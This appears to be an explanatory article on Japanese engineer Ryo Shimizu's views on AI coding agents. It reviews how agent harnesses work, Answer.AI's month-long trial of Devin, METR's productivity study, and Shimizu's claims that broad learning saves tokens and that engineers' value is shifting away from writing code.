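# Ryo Shimizu on AI agents and autonomous coding tools

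## Shimizu's trials of AI coding tools, 2024 to 2025

Ryo Shimizu (清水亮) is a Japanese software engineer and business executive who founded the AI company Ghelia (ギリア). He comments on coding agents, which are language models run in a loop with tools so they can read files, edit code, run it and react to the results. DeveloperZine's *教養とは、トークンを減らす技術である。清水亮氏が語るAI時代のエンジニアの資質*, the first half of an interview from October 2026, introduces him as someone who has watched AI change programming as both an engineer and the head of a business.

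Searches in Japanese for Shimizu's name with Cursor, Devin and Claude Code, three of the best-known coding tools of 2024 and 2025, turned up no account by Shimizu of trying any of them in those years, though such posts may well exist. Other programmers published detailed trials, which give a fair idea of the difficulties users faced at the time.

### How a coding agent works

A language model only produces text, so it cannot open a file or start a program on its own. A coding agent is ordinary software wrapped around the model that can do these things. The programmer Simon Willison calls this software a harness, and *58 posts tagged “agentic-engineering”* (Willison, 2026) describes it as extending the model through hidden prompts and callable tools. A tool is a small function, such as one that reads a file or runs a command. The hidden prompt lists the tools and the format for requesting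 one. When the model writes a request in that format, the harness carries it out and adds the result to the text that the model reads next.

Suppose a user reports that a booking form accepts 31 February as a date and asks for a fix. The model writes a short plan and a request to search the project for the code that checks dates. The harness runs the search and returns the matching lines. The model writes a replacement for the faulty lines, the harness saves it, and the model sends a request to run the project's tests. One test fails, and the harness returns the error message as text. The model uses that message and its first edit to write a second edit. This continues until the tests pass and the model writes a closing report, or until it stops without a fix or reaches a limit on time or money.

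Agents differ from autocomplete because they retry, but retrying is also where they go wrong. An agent can correct a mistake only if the loop returns some sign of it, such as a failing test. Badly organised code that runs produces no such sign, and an agent can seldom tell from an error message that the whole task is impossible. Repeated retries also cost money, because providers usually bill by the token, the unit of text (often part of a word) that a model reads and writes, and the model has to read the conversation so far on each pass.

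### Cursor, Devin and Claude Code

The three tools differ mostly in where the loop runs and how often a person checks it. *DevinとClaude Code ActionsでAI駆動開発を実践しよう* (H.O, 2025), an engineer's report from the Japanese internet group GMO, classifies Cursor as an editor, Claude Code as a command-line tool and Devin as an autonomous agent, and adds that these categories overlap.

Cursor is a code editor with AI built in. The developer opens a file, asks for a change and reviews the model's proposal before asking for the next one, so a mistake wastes only a minute or two.

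In March 2024 the startup Cognition announced Devin, a more ambitious product that it called a fully autonomous software engineer. Cognition had a team of medallists from the international programming olympiad and $21 million from investors led by Founders Fund. *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (Husain, Flath and Whitaker, 2025) describes how Devin worked. The user sends it a message in the workplace chat program Slack, as if to a colleague. Devin then starts its own isolated computer environment with a web browser, a code editor and a command line, and works there, reporting back in Slack and asking for passwords or keys when it needs them. The user can watch through a web page or do something else. At first only selected users had access. Cognition released Devin to the public in December 2024, at prices from $500 a month, according to Kano's *How to Let Devin AI Write Tests and Work Until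 CI Passes*.

Anthropic released Claude Code as a preview in February 2025. Developers start it in a terminal, the text window in which programmers type commands, rather than in an editor or a chat. Willison (2025), in *21 posts tagged “claude-code”*, describes it as letting the Claude model run tools in a loop on the user's own machine. It therefore works on the developer's actual files, whereas Devin worked on a copy in its own environment. Claude Code also keeps detailed logs of its use, which a small add-on called ccusage uses to estimate the cost in dollars per day, so anyone reporting a trial need not rely on memory for the cost.

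Developers also combined the tools. H.O's team at GMO had Devin write code and a version of Claude Code review it. The differences between the tools have since narrowed further. Real Python's *Devin* describes a command-line Devin that works on local files, much as Claude Code does, and can hand a job to the cloud version to finish in the background.

None of these designs determines how closely a person reads the resulting code. Devin can submit its work as a pull request, a proposed change that a careful team will review before adding it to the shared code. In vibe coding, by contrast, a person describes the software they want and accepts the AI's code with little or no reading. DeveloperZine dates the term to February 2025. Willison (2025), in *215 posts tagged “ai-assisted-programming”*, calls vibe coding the less responsible subset of programming with AI, and points to the programmer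 Salvatore Sanfilippo, who in July 2025 was using models heavily for code review, prototypes and design discussions. Sanfilippo also let them write parts of a program to clear specifications under strict supervision, but warned against relying on pure vibe coding.

### A month with Devin

Hamel Husain, Isaac Flath and Johno Whitaker worked at Answer.AI, an AI lab that routinely tries out developer tools. They had seen a lot of enthusiasm about Devin online but very few detailed accounts of anyone using it, so they gave it real work for a month.

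Early tests of Devin went well. Husain asked it to copy data from a database in the note-taking program Notion into a Google spreadsheet. Devin read Notion's technical documentation, guided Husain through Google's menus to set up access, and delivered a correctly formatted sheet. The task took about an hour, including a few minutes of Husain's time. The code was wordy but worked. Whitaker, using only a phone, had Devin build a planet tracker to check claims about the past positions of Jupiter and Saturn.

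After succeeding at its first two tasks, the team tried 18 more, which produced only one clear success. Of the 20 tasks in total, 14 failed, 3 succeeded and 3 were inconclusive.

Several of the failures seem to show the weakness of the loop described above. The team asked Devin to put multiple applications into a single deployment on the hosting service Railway, which Railway does not support. Devin tried for more than a day, inventing Railway features that do not exist. Each error showed that one attempt had failed, but Devin never concluded that every attempt would. When the team asked why a setup script was not passing on login keys, Devin kept examining the script, although the cause was elsewhere. When asked to collect an author's 25 most recent papers from Google Scholar, it got stuck trying to read the structure of the web pages and never got past that step.

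In other cases nothing visibly broke. Devin produced a small colour theme for a web page that appeared to work until the team noticed that the page was still showing its default colours. For an integration with Braintrust, a service for monitoring language models, it wrote so many layers of abstraction that simple operations became hard to follow. The team discarded this code and built the integration step by step in Cursor. Devin's code connecting the lab's note-taking program to another service was similarly hard to follow, and one member found it more confusing than code written from scratch would have been.

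Devin also did badly when it had to fit in with existing work. It could not set up a project in nbdev, a programming system that Answer.AI relied on, despite having the documentation. Its security review of fewer than 700 lines of code was full of false alarms, some about problems that did not exist, and the team suspected that asking a language model once would have worked better. Its research went little further than looking things up. When asked about summarising transcripts with accurate timestamps, it returned generic code and loosely related material.

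The lost time bothered Husain and colleagues more than the failures did. One member spent several hours trying to fix Devin's version of a feature that checks user input against a database for conflicts, then gave up and wrote the feature by hand in about 90 minutes. The team could not find a pattern to predict which tasks would work, and Whitaker found that even the jobs small enough for Devin were quicker to do alone. The team went back to tools such as Cursor, in which the developer guides the work and can correct a mistake before the next step builds on it.

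Twenty tasks are too few to show how well Devin does in general. Even if they were a random sample of programming work, 3 successes would fit a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 38%. The tasks all came from one lab, some involved unusual in-house tools, and in all but a couple of cases nobody did the same job another way for comparison. Still, the result conflicts less with Cognition's own numbers than with its advertising. At launch the company reported that Devin resolved 13.86% of the problems in SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real issues in open-source projects. That was roughly three times the rate of earlier systems, but Devin still failed on about six problems in seven. The lab's 15% success rate measures something different and is close to that figure partly by luck, but a careful reader of the launch announcement had no reason to expect Devin to work reliably without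 supervision.

Other users had better results with narrower tasks. Takeshi Kano, whose employer Ubie had recently adopted Devin, asked it over Slack to write missing tests for a body of code and was astonished at how smoothly it did so. The instruction in Kano's title, to keep working until continuous integration (CI) passes, probably explains much of this success. CI is a set of automatic checks that run on every proposed change, so Devin could check whether it was finished. Somebody still has to read the tests, because a test can pass without testing anything useful. By July 2025 Willison was linking to an account by Indragie Karunaratne, who had built Mac software since 2008 and had now released a Mac application built entirely by Claude Code. This is a single success by a very experienced developer, with no count of tasks like the one Answer.AI kept, but it is a finished product, the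 kind of evidence Husain's team had come to trust most.

### METR's randomized trial

All of these accounts rely on people judging their own work. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, tested how accurate such judgments are. It recruited 16 experienced developers to work on real tasks from large open-source projects they already knew well, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor. Because the choice was random, the tasks done with and without AI should have been about equally hard on average, so a difference in time could be attributed to the AI.

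Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers believed afterwards that AI had cut their time by 20%. For example, a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI would take 119 minutes with it, and a developer who believed AI had saved 20% would think the task needed about 149 minutes unaided. The developers could see how long a task took with AI, but they could only guess how long it would have taken without it, and they guessed too high.

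This matters for any self-reported trial, and would matter for Shimizu's. A programmer can reliably report that an agent built a working program in an afternoon for a few dollars, because the program, the time and the bill can all be checked. The claim that the same work would have taken a week by hand is a guess, and the developers in METR's study were bad at such guesses even about code they knew better than almost anyone. Reports of failure deserve some of the same caution, although Answer.AI's 90-minute rewrite is stronger evidence than most because the team did the job both with the agent and by hand.

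The trial did not show that AI slows programmers down in general. Someone who has maintained a project for years has little to gain from a tool that starts out unfamiliar with the code, but nearly the opposite is true of someone starting a small program in an unfamiliar language. The tools also changed quickly. In February 2026 METR reported that a second round of the experiment suggested a speedup, but it considered the evidence weak because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others held back tasks that they did not want to risk having to do without it. AI probably helps those people and tasks most, so the second round may well have understated the gain.

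## What Shimizu says coding agents change

Shimizu discussed coding agents in general terms in an interview with AIdiver, a Japanese publication about AI. DeveloperZine covered the interview in two parts in October 2026. Shimizu's two main claims are that broad learning reduces the number of tokens a person uses and that the value of engineers is moving away from writing code. Searches turned up no statement by Shimizu from 2025 or 2026 on AGI or when it might arrive.

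### The spreadsheet clone

DeveloperZine's introduction to the interview says AI can now write a clone of a spreadsheet program in 30 minutes, about twenty months after the term "vibe coding" appeared, as an example of how fast programming has changed. The introduction does not credit the clone to Shimizu, name the tool used or list what the clone could do.

The figure is hard to interpret without a list of features, because a spreadsheet can be a small program or an enormous one. The core is a grid whose cells can hold formulas. If B1 contains A1 × 3 and C1 contains B1 + 1, then changing A1 from 2 to 5 must change B1 from 6 to 15 and then C1 from 7 to 16. The program has to track which cells depend on which, and detect when two cells depend on each other. A student can write this core in a few hundred lines. Excel adds several hundred built-in functions, charts, support for decades of file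 formats and room for a million rows. By late 2026 it would be unremarkable for an agent to write the small version in half an hour, but it would be remarkable for one to write a full copy of Excel in that time.

The clone was probably vibe coding in the strict sense. If it had 3,000 lines, reading it at ten lines a minute would take five hours, so nobody could have read it properly in the 30 minutes. In *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)*, Willison (2025) objected that people were already using the term for any code written with AI, six weeks after the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined it. The distinction matters for the clone because 30 minutes may be the time it took to get a running program, with the code still to be read and tested.

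A clone is also unusually easy to request, because the model has learned from a great deal of writing about how spreadsheets behave, and the user can check the result against an existing product. Software for a need nobody has met before has neither advantage, so the 30 minutes is a poor guide to how long it would take to build.

### Broad learning and tokens

The title of the interview's first part gives Shimizu's claim that 教養 (kyōyō) is a technique for reducing tokens. The word roughly means general education or culture, beyond what a job requires. DeveloperZine's summary leaves out his reasoning, but it is most likely that people who know the name of an idea can ask for it in a word or two instead of describing it.

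Suppose a shop owner wants to add a feature to a spreadsheet program that an agent has built (the example is not Shimizu's). An owner who knows the term "pivot table" can ask for one in 23 words: "Add a pivot table to the sales sheet, with regions down the side, months across the top and total revenue in the cells." An owner who has never heard of pivot tables might use 70 words: "Make a new table from the sales sheet. Give it one row for each region and one column for each month. In each cell, add up the revenue from every sale in that region and month. Let me choose other columns of the sheet for the rows, the columns and the numbers, and choose whether to add, count or average them. Work everything out again whenever I change a choice."

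The difference of 47 words, or about 60 tokens, hardly matters by itself. If the model costs $5 per million tokens read, the longer version costs an extra cent and a half, even if the agent rereads the request on each of 50 passes.

The larger saving comes from avoiding a wrong build. Most people who don't know the term would leave out the sentence about choosing other columns, because they wouldn't think of it until they wanted to do it. The agent would then build a fixed table of regions and months, and the owner would have to ask for a change. If the conversation and files have reached 40,000 tokens by then, and the change takes 25 passes, the model reads another million tokens, which costs $5 (less if the provider discounts repeated text). Asking for a "pivot table" would have covered the missing requirement. The claim is therefore plausible, mostly because knowing the right concept prevents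 rework and much less because it shortens the request.

Pivot tables are ordinary office knowledge, though, and hardly count as 教養. Shimizu's claim is more interesting when applied to ideas from outside computing. Someone who understands double-entry bookkeeping can ask for it by name, without explaining that every transaction must appear in two accounts and that the two sides must balance. Someone who has only studied programming may build a simple list of payments and find out months later why accountants don't work that way. The concepts that save the most work probably come from the field the software serves, which is a reason to learn widely rather than learn more programming.

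Knowing a term in advance is worth less than Shimizu's slogan implies, because a user who lacks the word can describe the idea and ask the model what it is called, and a good agent may suggest a pivot table unprompted. It still helps to know that a tool exists, because someone who has never seen a pivot table may ask for twelve separate monthly reports and be satisfied with them. Using the term may also get a user more than they need. If they ask for a pivot table but only want one fixed table, they may get a panel of options they never use, and pay for the tokens that built it.

 

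Japanese companies already worry about what tokens cost. ProductZine's *トークンは福利厚生か人件費か* reports that speakers in different jobs at the first Newbee Conference, on 9 September 2026, all raised the problem of managing the tokens companies give their staff. Some companies there give everyone unlimited tokens, while others raise the limit only for people who have shown results. The speakers disagreed about the right policy but agreed that tokens are replacing human work and that this is changing what companies spend money on. An employee who gets the same result with fewer tokens is worth more to such a company, at least while tokens are expensive enough to ration.

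### What remains for engineers

Shimizu's second claim is about what engineers have left to do. They used to spend most of their time writing programs, but now AI writes more of the code while they wait. In DeveloperZine, Shimizu says what remains for them is "being human". He says value moves from the ability to implement things to psychology, broad learning and ordinary kindness, such as picking up an empty can when nobody is looking. The title of the second part describes the engineer companies will want as someone who can think of something for somebody else.

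The example of the empty can may have a practical argument behind it. Nobody assigns the job of picking up the can, so the person who does it has noticed a problem without being told. Software has many such problems. For example, users put up with a confusing form for years and never report it. If an agent can fix the form in ten minutes, the hard part is noticing that it bothers people and caring enough to fix it.

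The argument is weakest where it infers that kindness will become valuable because code has become easy to produce. When one part of a job gets easier, value tends to shift to the parts that now limit progress. Those could just as well be reviewing code, testing it, keeping it secure or taking responsibility when it fails, and most of these need technical skill. An engineer waiting for one agent can also start a second one, or read what the first one wrote earlier.

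The 2026 study *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer did double, and the share later reverted did not rise. This supports Shimizu's premise that producing code has become much easier. But developers under such an order can split one change into two pull requests, and reverting the same share of twice as many pull requests still means twice as many reverts. The title also suggests that review is the new constraint, which favours engineers who can read code well.

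Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. Something other than writing code was evidently limiting releases. It could be the difficulty of deciding what is worth making, which would fit Shimizu's argument, or review, testing and approval.

Downloads did not rise to match either. This is the result closest to Shimizu's claim, because an engineer who thinks of something for somebody else should be more likely to make software that people want. But people have limited time to try new programs, so downloads might have lagged even if every new program had been made with other people in mind.

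Neither study measured kindness, knowledge of psychology or breadth of learning, so neither can show that engineers with more of them do better. The claim about tokens would be easier to test. Researchers could give people with different backgrounds the same problem and the same agent, then compare how many tokens each person used to reach a result that an independent judge accepted. Agents such as Claude Code already log token use.

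The second part of the interview also covers business staff and training, though DeveloperZine's summary does not give Shimizu's views on either. Both topics raise problems for his argument. Business staff often know the customers better than engineers do, so if understanding people matters most and an agent can write the code, some of the value Shimizu assigns to engineers may lie with business staff instead. Engineers have traditionally learned to judge code by writing a lot of it, so a company that trains newcomers mainly in psychology and general culture would still need another way to teach them to recognize when the agent's code is wrong.
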